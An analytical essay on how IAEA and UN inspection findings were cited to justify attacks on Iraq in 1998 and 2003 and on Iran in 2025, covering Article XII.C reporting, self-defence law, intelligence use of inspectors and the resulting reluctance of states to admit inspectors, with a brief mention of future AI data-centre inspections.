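# Inspection findings as grounds for military attack, and their effect on states' willingness to admit inspectors

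## How an inspection finding is made and what it legally permits

In an international inspection, a state lets outside officials check whether it is keeping an agreement, usually one about weapons. The best-known inspecting body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in Vienna with some 180 member states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every party except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the Agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors report what they find, but they command no troops and can punish nobody. Yet governments have cited inspectors' reports when explaining military attacks on the inspected state, as with Iraq in 1998 and 2003, where special UN commissions worked beside the IAEA, and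 Iran in June 2025. A state that expects such an attack has a reason to keep inspectors out. The same reason could make governments reluctant to open their data centres to inspection under a future agreement on artificial intelligence.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

Inspection starts with each state declaring to the IAEA how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare each facility with its declared layout and keep it under surveillance. Secret sites are harder to find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the Agency relies on tips volunteered by national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, and on its own more limited information. Inspectors investigate suspect sites far more often in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement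 that gives the IAEA wider access and more information.

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Agency's founding treaty of 1956, sets out how an inspection finding reaches the UN Security Council. Inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff. The Director General must pass the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board must call on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the procedure as clear and automatic in theory, but in practice a matter of steering through "treacherous political waters".

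Politics enters at the finding because the Board's members, who vote on it, are governments. Each has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting decides. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, or 24 of 35, so 13 votes are enough if only 24 members attend and all of them vote.

These governments vote on whether a state is in non-compliance, a term with no agreed definition. Carlson (2022) argues in *IAEA safeguards* that it means a material breach, that is, a breach of something essential to the agreement's purpose. The clearest case is diverting nuclear material to a bomb. But the diplomats who negotiated the model safeguards agreement, which the IAEA issued in 1972, doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion. They therefore wrote paragraph 19, which lets the Board make the same report if the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board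 must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A state's refusal to cooperate can also lead to a finding, without any conclusion about diversion.

Carlson argues that the Board should decide on a balance of probabilities and cannot infer a weapons purpose just because it does not know what some material was for. This standard fits awkwardly with paragraph 19, which concerns what inspectors could not verify, because it requires evidence of what the state did. The Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran contained both a finding of breach and a finding of inability to verify.

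The Board can withhold a finding of non-compliance even when it considers a breach very serious, as it did with South Korea in 2004 and Egypt between 2005 and 2008. Both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. Carlson defends these decisions on the grounds that the failures reflected poor training, a weak regulator and miscommunication. Carlson argues that the proper question is whether an omission could be part of a path towards a weapon, as an undeclared enrichment plant could be. The distinction is reasonable, but applying it requires judging a state's intentions, and a government on bad terms with most of the Board has reason to doubt that it would be judged as leniently.

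The duty to report to the Council has also proved flexible in practice. On Carlson's reading of the negotiating history, a Board that finds non-compliance must report it. However, the Board waited fifteen months after its finding against Iran before asking the Director General to do so. The vote, on 9 September 2026, was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to the Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Such a referral puts the matter before the Council but does not oblige it to act. Russia and China, two of the three states that voted no, can veto any Council sanctions.

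The Agency's own penalties are those of an aid organisation, which is largely what its founders intended it to be. The Board may cut off assistance and ask for material and equipment back. The General Conference, the yearly assembly of all members, may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it. *IAEA safeguards sanctions*, by Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, notes that the Agency has practically no other formal sanctions.

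### When a state may use force

The UN Charter governs the use of force. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two exceptions. Under Article 42 the Security Council may order or authorise military action if it considers sanctions and other peaceful measures inadequate. Under Article 51 a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", and must immediately report its actions to the Council.

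Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence may begin. On the strictest reading, a state has to wait for the attack. Others accept force against an imminent attack. Under the classic test of imminence, which US Secretary of State Daniel Webster formulated in 1841, the need to act must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time for deliberation. A looser view extends imminence to the last moment at which a state can still stop an enemy from acquiring a weapon, even if no attack is on its way.

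In its June 2025 letter to the Security Council, Israel drew on the looser view. *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025) reports that Israel cited imminent Iranian attacks and a "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting the bomb. Israel added that the two countries were already in an armed conflict because of Iran's missile strikes in 2024. Some international lawyers think a state in an ongoing conflict does not need a new attack before it strikes. The United States claimed to be defending Israel, so its legal case depends on Israel's.

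Galbraith calls the legality of Israel's strikes "tenuous". The argument that Israel faced an imminent attack works only if the law allows force before an attack occurs and the facts met the traditional test. In the nearest precedent, Israel gave similar reasons for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. Even those who accept the theory that the strikes were part of an ongoing conflict require each strike to be necessary and proportionate. Galbraith sees significant questions on both counts, because of the time since Iran's last direct strikes and the scale of the Israeli campaign.

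An IAEA finding cannot fill these gaps. The Board has no authority over the use of force to pass on to a member state. When a question of peace and security comes up, Article III of the Statute requires the Agency to notify the Security Council. The Board judges whether a state broke a safeguards agreement, or whether inspectors can rule out diversion, while self-defence depends on whether an armed attack has begun or is about to begin. A state can hide uranium for years without being about to attack anyone. A finding that inspectors cannot tell what happened is also a poor substitute for the knowledge needed to claim that an attack is imminent.

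A finding can still serve as evidence, which makes it useful to an attacker. A government that pleads necessity will cite it to show that the danger is real and that inspections have done all they can. Parliaments and newspapers may then treat it as much more than evidence.

### The resolutions against attacks on nuclear sites

After the attack on Osirak, the IAEA's General Conference declared in 1983 that all armed attacks on peaceful nuclear installations ought to be explicitly prohibited. The existing treaty ban, in a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, covered only nuclear power stations, not research reactors or enrichment plants. In 1985 the Conference went further and described any armed attack on, or threat against, nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" as a violation of the principles of the UN Charter, of international law and of the IAEA's Statute. In 1990 it added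 that if a safeguarded facility were attacked, the Security Council "would have to act immediately". The Director General collected these texts in the IAEA's *Prohibition of All Armed Attacks Against Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes* (1991).

General Conference resolutions against attacks on nuclear facilities have little legal weight, because Article V of the IAEA Statute allows the Conference only to discuss such matters and make recommendations. In the 1985 resolution, members urged one another to adopt binding rules against such attacks, which suggests they did not consider the resolution itself binding. According to the IAEA's record of the meeting, the resolution passed without a vote, although the United States stated its opposition and its delegate wanted the subject left to the Committee on Disarmament.

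The 1990 text, which Iran drafted, went to a roll call and received 46 votes in favour and seven against, with 28 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1990). The United States voted no, and its delegate argued that the Agency had neither the competence nor the mandate to discuss the legal and military aspects of the question. India tried to extend the text from "safeguarded" to all "peaceful" facilities and lost by 55 votes to 10.

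That dispute over an adjective affects what a finding can do. The 1985 wording protects sites devoted to peaceful purposes, so an attacker will argue that the sites of a state in non-compliance no longer qualify, and will cite the Board's vote as proof. The 1990 wording protects sites under safeguards, a status that a finding does not change. The Director General recalled both resolutions when Israel attacked Iran, but neither had any visible effect. That September Iran proposed a new resolution condemning the strikes, then withdrew it. Western diplomats said the United States had warned of cuts to the Agency's funding, according to TRT World's *Iran retracts its UN resolution over nuclear site attacks*.

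### What an attacker can take from an inspection

An inspection gives a potential attacker a finding that can help justify an attack, and targeting information about places, buildings and people that would help bombs or saboteurs reach them. A state can hope to avoid an adverse finding by keeping its agreement, but it must still show inspectors where its buildings are. Inspectors may need just as many floor plans to clear a fully compliant state as to report a violation.

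On paper, Article XII.A.6 of the Statute gives inspectors wide access. They may enter at all times and reach all places and data, and any person whose work involves the material under safeguards, though their actual access in a given country depends on that country's agreement. Several rules are meant to keep what they learn from spreading. Under Article VII.F, staff may not disclose confidential information they learn through their duties or take instructions from any outside source, and member states undertake not to influence them. The Agency chooses inspectors for a country only after consulting its government, which may send officials to accompany them. The model safeguards agreement adds that the Agency may not pass what it learns to any other state, except that it may give the Board specific information the Board needs.

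The exception for the Board matters because the Board consists of governments. The Statute reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so the United States always has one, and a state that fears an American attack knows that Washington will receive the Director General's reports on it. An intelligence agency that has tipped off the inspectors about a building may also learn from the next report whether it was right.

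On 14 May 2025 inspectors visited Fordow, the underground enrichment plant that the United States bombed five weeks later, and took some pages of a design document back to Vienna by mistake. The pages described part of the plant's interior. The Agency returned them on 26 May and expressed regret. In August Iran called this a breach of the safeguards agreement and objected to the two inspectors' continued designation. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Director General replied that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that no breach of confidentiality had occurred. He may well be right, but Iran's reaction shows how easily a clerical mistake can look like spying after an attack.

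Many states have nonetheless accepted the risk. Baker pointed out in 2023, before anyone had bombed Fordow, that nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

### Ground and cause

An attacker may cite a finding that did not cause the attack. Suppose there are two countries, Arland and Borland. Arland's generals have spent a year preparing to bomb a factory in Borland and have fixed the date. The day before, inspectors report that Borland hid some barrels there. The bombers leave on schedule, and Arland's president reads from the report on television. The report is a ground for the attack, meaning a reason the attacker gives in public, but it is not a cause, because the attack would have happened that night without it. Suppose instead that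 Arland's cabinet was split and the report persuaded two ministers to support the attack. The report is then a cause, meaning something without which the attack would not have happened, or not then, even if the president never mentioned it.

Other governments hear the speech in which an attacker cites an inspection report, but they don't see the cabinet minutes. A third country may therefore grow wary of inspectors even if the report had no effect on the decision to attack. A chilling effect is a fall in a state's willingness to admit or help inspectors because it fears that an attacker will use their findings or their information. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, expressed this fear bluntly at the General Conference in September 2025 when he asked, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, "what are safeguards worth if safeguarded nuclear facilities can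 be bombed with impunity?"

A state that refuses inspectors keeps the layout of its sites secret, but on Carlson's account refusal is sufficient reason for a finding of non-compliance. The state may therefore receive that finding anyway, while its enemies are left to imagine what is inside. It is hard to establish whether states refuse because they fear that inspections will be used to justify an attack or to choose targets. Some will refuse because they have something to hide, and the two motives look much alike from outside.

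## Iraq in 1998: an inspection report followed within a day by bombing

Iraq in the 1990s had two motives for keeping inspectors out. It had weapons programmes to hide, and it had good reason to suspect that the inspectors were helping foreign intelligence services. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and gave the nuclear programme to the IAEA. Governments lent UNSCOM its staff, more than 7,000 inspectors over seven years according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999). UNSCOM's leaders had hoped to finish in as little as a year, but they had not anticipated Iraq's concealment. The reasons for that concealment became clearer only after Saddam Hussein's fall in 2003.

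Iraq repeatedly restricted the inspectors during 1998, and on 31 October it ended cooperation altogether. On 14 November, with US aircraft already in the air to bomb it, Iraq promised to cooperate unconditionally. President Clinton recalled the planes, and the inspectors returned on 17 November. If UNSCOM's next report showed full cooperation, the Security Council would review how far Iraq had disarmed, which Iraq hoped would lead to an end to economic sanctions. If it did not, the United States and Britain would attack. Prime Minister Tony Blair had told Parliament to expect "No warnings. No wrangling. No negotiation." (Hansard, 1998).

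### What Richard Butler reported

Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, signed his report on 15 December. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan sent it to the Security Council that evening with a letter from the IAEA. Both are annexes to Annan (1998), *Letter Dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*.

Butler made several specific complaints. UNSCOM had asked for 12 sets of documents on chemical weapons and missiles. Iraq answered one request, with 64 pages that on a first reading did not contain what the inspectors wanted. It also refused to return an air force paper, found in July, that recorded how many special munitions Iraq had used in the 1980s. On 5 December the inspectors rejected the conditions that Iraqi officials set for photographing bombs. On 11 December officials kept inspectors out of a building because it was a Friday.

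The inspectors also went to six places to look for banned material. Iraq let them into a military complex at Taji and a security service's cable office without conditions. It said the next site was a headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath Party, and the inspectors did not get satisfactory access despite long discussions there. They found that Iraq had already emptied the former headquarters of the Special Security Organization, which guarded Saddam Hussein, and concluded that it had also prepared the offices of the state arms corporation for their visit. The remaining site appeared to be a private house. Butler then cancelled the other searches his team had planned.

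He also recorded that Iraq had cooperated with most inspections of sites already under monitoring. He nonetheless concluded that Iraq had not kept its promise, that it had imposed new restrictions, and that UNSCOM could not do its "substantive disarmament work". Much like an IAEA Board acting under paragraph 19, he reported what his inspectors could not verify. He did not report finding weapons and wrote nothing about force.

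The IAEA's letter was far more favorable to Iraq. Its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, listed 28 inspections at known sites, 11 at new ones and 113 visits to collect environmental samples, and wrote that Iraq had provided the necessary cooperation. Annan called UNSCOM's account "a mixed picture" and offered the Council three options, including giving Iraq more time.

*Iraq Contends International Law Flouted* (United Nations, 1998) records a complaint by Iraq's ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, that Butler had picked five incidents out of 300. The low proportion means less than it seems to, because hundreds of visits without incident to known sites prove little about a party office that Iraq would not open. Iraq had to cooperate fully, so a few refusals were enough to fail the test, and everyone knew that failing would lead to an air attack.

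### From the report to the bombs

During the night of 15 December, a US diplomat telephoned Annan to tell him that American personnel in Iraq were being asked to leave. The United States also advised Butler to withdraw his staff, and he ordered them out. Butler informed Annan of the withdrawal but did not consult him, according to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1998). ElBaradei moved his inspectors to Bahrain because they depended on UNSCOM's transport and supplies.

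On 16 December the Security Council began private talks on the reports shortly before noon, New York time. At six that evening Clinton announced on television that he had ordered the strikes. According to the Arms Control Association, US and British forces fired about 415 cruise missiles and flew about 650 aircraft sorties against more than 100 targets over four days.

Both leaders relied heavily on Butler's report. In his *Address to the Nation Announcing Military Strikes on Iraq* (1998), Clinton read out its conclusion that UNSCOM could not do "the substantive disarmament work" the Council had given it, but shortened the phrase to "the work". He then claimed that the inspectors were in effect calling any further work in Iraq "a sham", which does not fit well with Butler's account of the monitoring inspections. In the House of Commons, Blair called the report "clear and damning" and gave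 its clarity as a reason for acting at once. His Foreign Secretary, Robin Cook, called the report his "starting point" when he opened the debate (Hansard, 1998).

The two governments based their legal case on earlier Security Council resolutions and cited Butler's findings as evidence that Iraq had breached them. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, replied that no state could enforce the Council's resolutions on its own authority. He and his Chinese colleague also blamed Butler personally.

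It is harder to judge whether the report caused the attack. The Arms Control Association dates the order to 13 December, two days before Butler signed the report, and says Washington and London expected it to be negative. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Desert Fox*, a short official history, places the planning in the autumn. But Clinton could still have revoked the order, as he had in November with planes in the air. The Independent reported that he and Blair agreed on the action by telephone at midday on 16 December, after discussing the report the night before. A clean report would have made the attack very hard to defend, since both men had based their case for it on how Iraq treated the inspectors. The finding was therefore probably one cause of the attack on that date, even though the military did not wait for the report.

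Critics suggested another cause for the bombing. The House of Representatives was debating whether to impeach Clinton, and the British MP George Galloway accused him of bombing Iraq to escape impeachment. Clinton and Blair denied it. They said they chose the date because they needed surprise and because Ramadan was due to begin that weekend.

The order of 13 December also raises the question of how Washington knew what Butler would write. Dixon collects American press reports on this in the Australian newspaper Green Left. Butler first briefed US officials on 11 December, according to several participants cited in the New York Times. Unnamed sources in the Washington Post said officials had "played a direct role in shaping Butler's text". Crosette (1998) reported in the New York Times that Russia accused Butler of colluding with Washington and demanded that he resign. Butler answered on 17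 December that his findings were factual and his own. He insisted that the report "danced to no one's tune", according to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy.

The early order makes it likely that US officials knew in advance what the report would conclude. The claim that they helped write the conclusions rests on unnamed sources, and Iraq's ambassador tended to excuse the incidents rather than deny them. Even so, Iraq had no way to check how Butler arrived at his wording.

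### What US intelligence took from the inspections

On 6 January 1999, three weeks after the bombing, the Washington Post reported that Annan's confidants believed UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces (Gellman, 1999). Annan's spokesman replied the same day that the Secretary-General had "only rumours" and that Butler had categorically denied the allegations (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM*, 1999). Within two days, US officials had confirmed much of the story.

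Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, described how the operation grew. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, proposed that inspectors carry commercial radio scanners. UNSCOM's then chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, agreed. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors recorded the coded radio traffic of the units that guarded Saddam Hussein and hid his weapons, and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic receivers that relayed the traffic by satellite to the National Security Agency, the US eavesdropping service.

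Washington gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the information it considered relevant to disarmament. It kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government. Officials called the extra material a bonus and claimed it had been of little value. UNSCOM could not tell whether it was receiving everything it should. In 1996 Ekeus had complained to the director of the CIA that his commission had seen no data from three of its own collection missions.

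In an article on 2 March, Gellman (1999) described a separate operation that the United States had hidden from UNSCOM's chairmen. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors used to collect the tapes in person. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives and hid antennas in them to intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The officials involved had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspection and decided that Iraq was unlikely to find out.

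The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that the US government had confirmed the radio intercepts, but its spokesmen refused to comment directly on the hidden antennas. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. But US spokesmen who had earlier denied planting agents in UNSCOM declined to repeat the denial. Butler said privately that if the reports were true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

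UNSCOM had drifted into this position because it was searching for things that Iraq was hiding, and governments owned the best tools for doing so. Gordon Oehler, a former CIA official, told Weiner that secret information would be useless if all member states could see it. So the United States kept control of its equipment, and UNSCOM became less able to answer for what its staff were doing. Mother Jones' *Clinton's Other War* (1999) quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, answering "I don't" when a reporter asked where he drew the line between spying and gathering information.

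### Whether the information helped choose targets

The military analyst William Arkin made the strongest claim about targeting in his Washington Post article *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999). Arkin had the target list and had been in touch with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. He reported that the folders UNSCOM compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used to attack them.

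According to Arkin, 49 of the 100 targets belonged to the regime itself, including palaces, secret police and the barracks of individual guard battalions. Another 35 were air defences, and only 13 were facilities linked to chemical or biological weapons or missiles. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded US forces in the region, had insisted on hitting only sites identified with high certainty. The suspected missile plants qualified because UNSCOM monitored them by camera and its inspectors had catalogued equipment there that Iraq could not replace. Planners left out suspected production sites for chemical and biological agents because they could not locate them precisely enough.

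Arkin's list shows what the United States bombed, but his account of the folders relies on unnamed sources. Spies, satellites and the 1991 campaign could have supplied many of the same addresses. Still, his account is plausible, and it is very discouraging for a state deciding whether to admit inspectors. Iraq lost plants that it had let UNSCOM monitor, while sites that the inspectors had never located escaped the bombing.

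### Four years without inspectors, and Resolution 1284

Iraq did not admit UN disarmament inspectors again until November 2002. The bombing cannot explain its earlier obstruction, since Iraq had already ended all of UNSCOM's activities on 31 October 1998. Spying was also not its only grievance. In January 1999, Weiner reported that Iraq would accept no more inspections until the embargo ended completely.

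Even so, in November 1998 Iraq had readmitted inspectors within days, when doing so could still prevent an attack. After the bombing, it had less to gain from letting them back. It also now had public confirmation that inspectors had carried listening equipment. Blair had told Parliament that Britain and the United States could contain Iraq "even without UNSCOM, if necessary".

On 17 December 1999, a year after the bombing, the Security Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favour, and China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained (United Nations, 1999). RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, had reported in January 1999 that France was asking for inspectors who were not on loan from governments.

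The resolution largely met that request. In paragraph 6, the Security Council made the new inspectors international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. This answered an Iraqi complaint that inspectors who stayed on their governments' payrolls were spies. UNMOVIC noted in its organisational plan that the resolution also required it to recruit from the broadest possible geographical base.

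The Secretary-General, in consultation with the Council, would also appoint a College of Commissioners, a group of experts who would meet regularly to advise the chairman on policy and on his written reports. Those reports would go to the Council through the Secretary-General. These changes would make it harder for a chairman to settle a report's wording privately with one government. The Council also stated its intention to suspend sanctions for renewable periods of 120 days once UNMOVIC and the IAEA had reported full cooperation for 120 days, so that a good report would bring a definite reward.

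These changes addressed who employed the inspectors and who saw their drafts. If Gellman's account is right, they would not have stopped the hidden antennas, because UNSCOM's chairmen had never known about them. An intelligence officer could also still become an inspector by signing a UN contract. UNMOVIC would still need intelligence from governments to find what Iraq was hiding, and it inherited UNSCOM's archives, parts of which American targeters had already used, according to Arkin. The resolution also did not restrict how governments could use UNMOVIC's reports, so the United States and Britain could still cite one as grounds for another attack. Iraq kept the new inspectors out for almost three years.

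## Iraq in 2003: how inspectors' reports were used to justify invasion

On 12 September 2002, President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that Iraq must disarm or face action. Four days later Iraq, which had refused to admit UNMOVIC, offered to let inspectors return "without conditions". The United States replied that there was nothing to discuss and that Iraq was stalling, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. Washington wanted a Security Council resolution that authorised force if Iraq failed to comply. France and Russia thought the American and British draft set too low a threshold for war, Arms Control Today reported. Council members negotiated the text for weeks.

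### The final opportunity

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1441*. It decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its disarmament obligations, in particular because it had not cooperated with inspectors. Under treaty law, a material breach by one side can entitle the other to suspend its own obligations, which in Iraq's case meant the 1991 ceasefire. But the Council also gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply".

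To take that opportunity, Iraq had 30 days to hand over a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, including work it considered civilian. It had to give inspectors immediate access to any building, including presidential sites. Inspectors could question anyone in private and could choose to do so outside Iraq. The Council also asked all governments to pass on intelligence and to recommend sites to search and people to interview. Iraq had long complained that inspectors worked for foreign intelligence services, and it now had to admit inspectors who would be guided partly by intelligence from those services.

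The Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, as it had the ceasefire terms of 1991. *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply* (Kirgis, 2002) explains that this chapter allows the Council to identify threats to peace and act against them. Iraq therefore had a binding duty to cooperate, and the Council reminded it of the "serious consequences" of further violations.

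The resolution was much less clear about who would decide that Iraq had failed. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach, to be reported to the Council "for assessment". The heads of the two inspectorates had to report any Iraqi interference, and the Council would then meet to "consider the situation". France and Russia had ensured that the matter would return to the Council, but the text did not expressly require a second vote before anyone used force.

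### What the inspectors reported

Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer, chaired UNMOVIC. He had run the IAEA when it failed to notice Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1980s. His inspectors resumed work on 27 November 2002 alongside IAEA inspectors under ElBaradei. Blix and ElBaradei gave the Security Council their main reports on 27 January, 14 February and 7 March 2003.

Blix was most critical of Iraq in January. In *An Update on Inspection* (2003), he reported that Iraq was mostly cooperating on process but not on substance. His staff had carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites. Iraq had let them into every site, promptly in all but one case, even on Fridays and Christmas Day. But it set extra conditions for guaranteeing the safety of a U-2 surveillance plane, and none of the 11 people inspectors had asked to interview privately would speak without an Iraqi official present.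 Most of Iraq's declaration of about 12,000 pages reprinted earlier documents.

Iraq had also handed over the air force paper that it had refused to give UNSCOM in 1998. According to the paper, the air force dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but Iraq had declared 19,500. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix had "strong indications" that Iraq had made more anthrax than the 8,500 litres it admitted, and had kept some after the date it gave for destroying it all. Inspectors had found empty rocket warheads for chemical weapons in a fairly new bunker. Blix thought that Iraq might have overlooked them, as it claimed, or that they could be "the tip of a submerged iceberg".

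ElBaradei was much more positive on the same day. In the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003), he reported that 139 inspections at some 106 locations had found no prohibited nuclear activity. American officials suspected that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. ElBaradei's preliminary view was that the tubes were consistent with Iraq's explanation that they were for conventional rockets. According to the United Nations press record, he expected to give "credible assurance" within a few months that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, and called those months "a valuable investment in peace".

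In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix said that UNMOVIC had conducted more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a few empty chemical munitions that Iraq should have declared. He warned about the missing chemical agent, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he did not rule out that they did. He reported one clear violation, the Al Samoud 2 missile, which Iraq had declared but which missile experts unanimously concluded could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres.

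Three weeks later Iraq was destroying those missiles. It had scrapped 34 by 7 March, Blix told the Council in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003). Inspectors had looked for the mobile biological laboratories and underground weapons factories reported by intelligence agencies and found neither. Ten people had accepted private interviews on UNMOVIC's terms, seven of them in the past week. Blix considered Iraq's latest efforts "active", or even "proactive", but not "immediate" as the Council had demanded. He estimated that resolving the main remaining questions would take months, rather than weeks or years.

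After 218 inspections at 141 sites, ElBaradei had by then found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. His experts thought it unlikely that the tubes were related to centrifuges. They had also concluded that documents supplied by several governments about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The Irish Times' *US, British claims relied on fake documents, ElBaradei tells UN* reported that he had also cast doubt on the rest of the public American and British evidence about a nuclear revival. He and Blix had still not established what had happened to Iraq's old anthrax, nerve agent and chemical bombs.

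### What Powell quoted

The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, addressed the Council on 5 February, between the first two of these reports. He said that he had come partly to support the "core assessments" of Blix and ElBaradei, and he quoted a sentence from each, including Blix's remark that Iraq appeared "not to have come to a genuine acceptance" of disarmament. Iraq's official reply, on ReliefWeb, objected that Blix had been comparing Iraq with South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons by choice. This objection was weak, since Blix plainly meant the comparison as criticism. The reply's stronger point was that Blix had also spoken of the cooperation he had received. When Powell (2003) described Iraq's obstruction in *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, he did not mention that inspectors had entered every site they asked to see.

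Powell treated ElBaradei less fairly, quoting him as reporting that Iraq's declaration "did not provide any new information" on certain questions left open since 1998. ElBaradei began that sentence by noting that the declaration matched what the IAEA already knew of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. In the next sentence he added that the open questions "do not constitute unresolved disarmament issues". Powell's quotation sounded like a serious charge, but ElBaradei was describing gaps in the history of a programme that the Agency considered dismantled.

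Powell also cited about 2,000 pages of documents that inspectors, acting on intelligence, had taken from a scientist's home. He called them "dramatic confirmation" that Iraq was hiding files. ElBaradei had already told the Council that the papers did not appear to reflect current weapons work. In an IAEA update on 14 February, he added that they seemed to be the scientist's personal files and changed none of the Agency's conclusions. Blix was more suspicious, and in January had said that Iraqis were deliberately keeping documents in private homes.

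Powell also presented satellite pictures of an ammunition depot at Taji. He identified a truck in them as a decontamination vehicle, a sign of chemical weapons, and pointed out that it had gone by the time the inspectors came. He said this raised a "worrisome suspicion" that someone had warned Iraq. Blix replied that the two pictures were taken weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could have been routine. He had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq ever knew in advance where his teams were going.

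Powell's most consequential omission was from paragraph 4 of the resolution. He quoted it up to the words "further material breach" but left out the next clause, which required a report to the Council for assessment. Although he was speaking to the Council and urging it to respond, he had already declared the breach "irrefutable and undeniable", a judgement that the clause reserved for further discussion.

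### From "unaccounted for" to "possession"

Inspectors call weapons unaccounted for when the amount they estimate a state made or imported exceeds the amount it can prove it used or destroyed. The difference may still be in storage, but it may also have been destroyed without a record, or never have existed because the estimate was wrong. Iraq's 6,500 missing bombs were the gap between two Iraqi figures for the number used in the Iran-Iraq War, which had ended fifteen years earlier.

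In September 2002, Blair described the gap in accounting for Iraq's weapons fairly accurately. He told Parliament that up to 360 tonnes of chemical warfare agent, along with other stocks, had been "missing and unaccounted for" when UNSCOM left in 1998 (Hansard, 2002). But on 25 February 2003 he asked for evidence that Iraq had destroyed the agents and weapons "that the UN proved he had in 1999" (Hansard, 2003). The UN had not proved this. A month earlier, Blix had reminded the Council that the two reports of early 1999 "do not contend that weapons of mass destruction remain in Iraq", though they did not rule it out.

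Powell's speech also moved, within a few sentences, from agent that was unaccounted for to agent that he claimed Iraq had. He cited UNMOVIC's figure of about 1,000 tonnes for the first, then gave a "conservative estimate" that Iraq currently had a stockpile of between 100 and 500 tons.

On 18 March Blair asked the House of Commons to approve the war. He listed the anthrax, mustard gas, nerve agent and munitions that inspectors had left "unaccounted for" and, according to Hansard, called the claim that Saddam Hussein had chosen to destroy them "palpably absurd". He also quoted UNMOVIC's new 173-page paper on open questions, which recorded a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had not been destroyed and "may still exist". The inspectors' own judgement therefore gave Blair substantial support on anthrax, but on most of the other items he treated missing records as proof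 that the weapons still existed.

Two days later Sir Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador, told the Council that the invasion had begun. In his *Letter dated 20 March 2003*, he claimed that the Council had reiterated in Resolution 1441 that "Iraq's possession of weapons of mass destruction" threatened peace. The corresponding passage of the resolution concerns the threat from Iraq's "non-compliance" and from the "proliferation" of such weapons. In 2002 the Council had not found that Iraq possessed any, and it had sent in inspectors largely to find out whether it did.

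The Independent later quoted Blair's "palpably absurd" alongside US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's concession that Iraq might have destroyed its weapons before the war.

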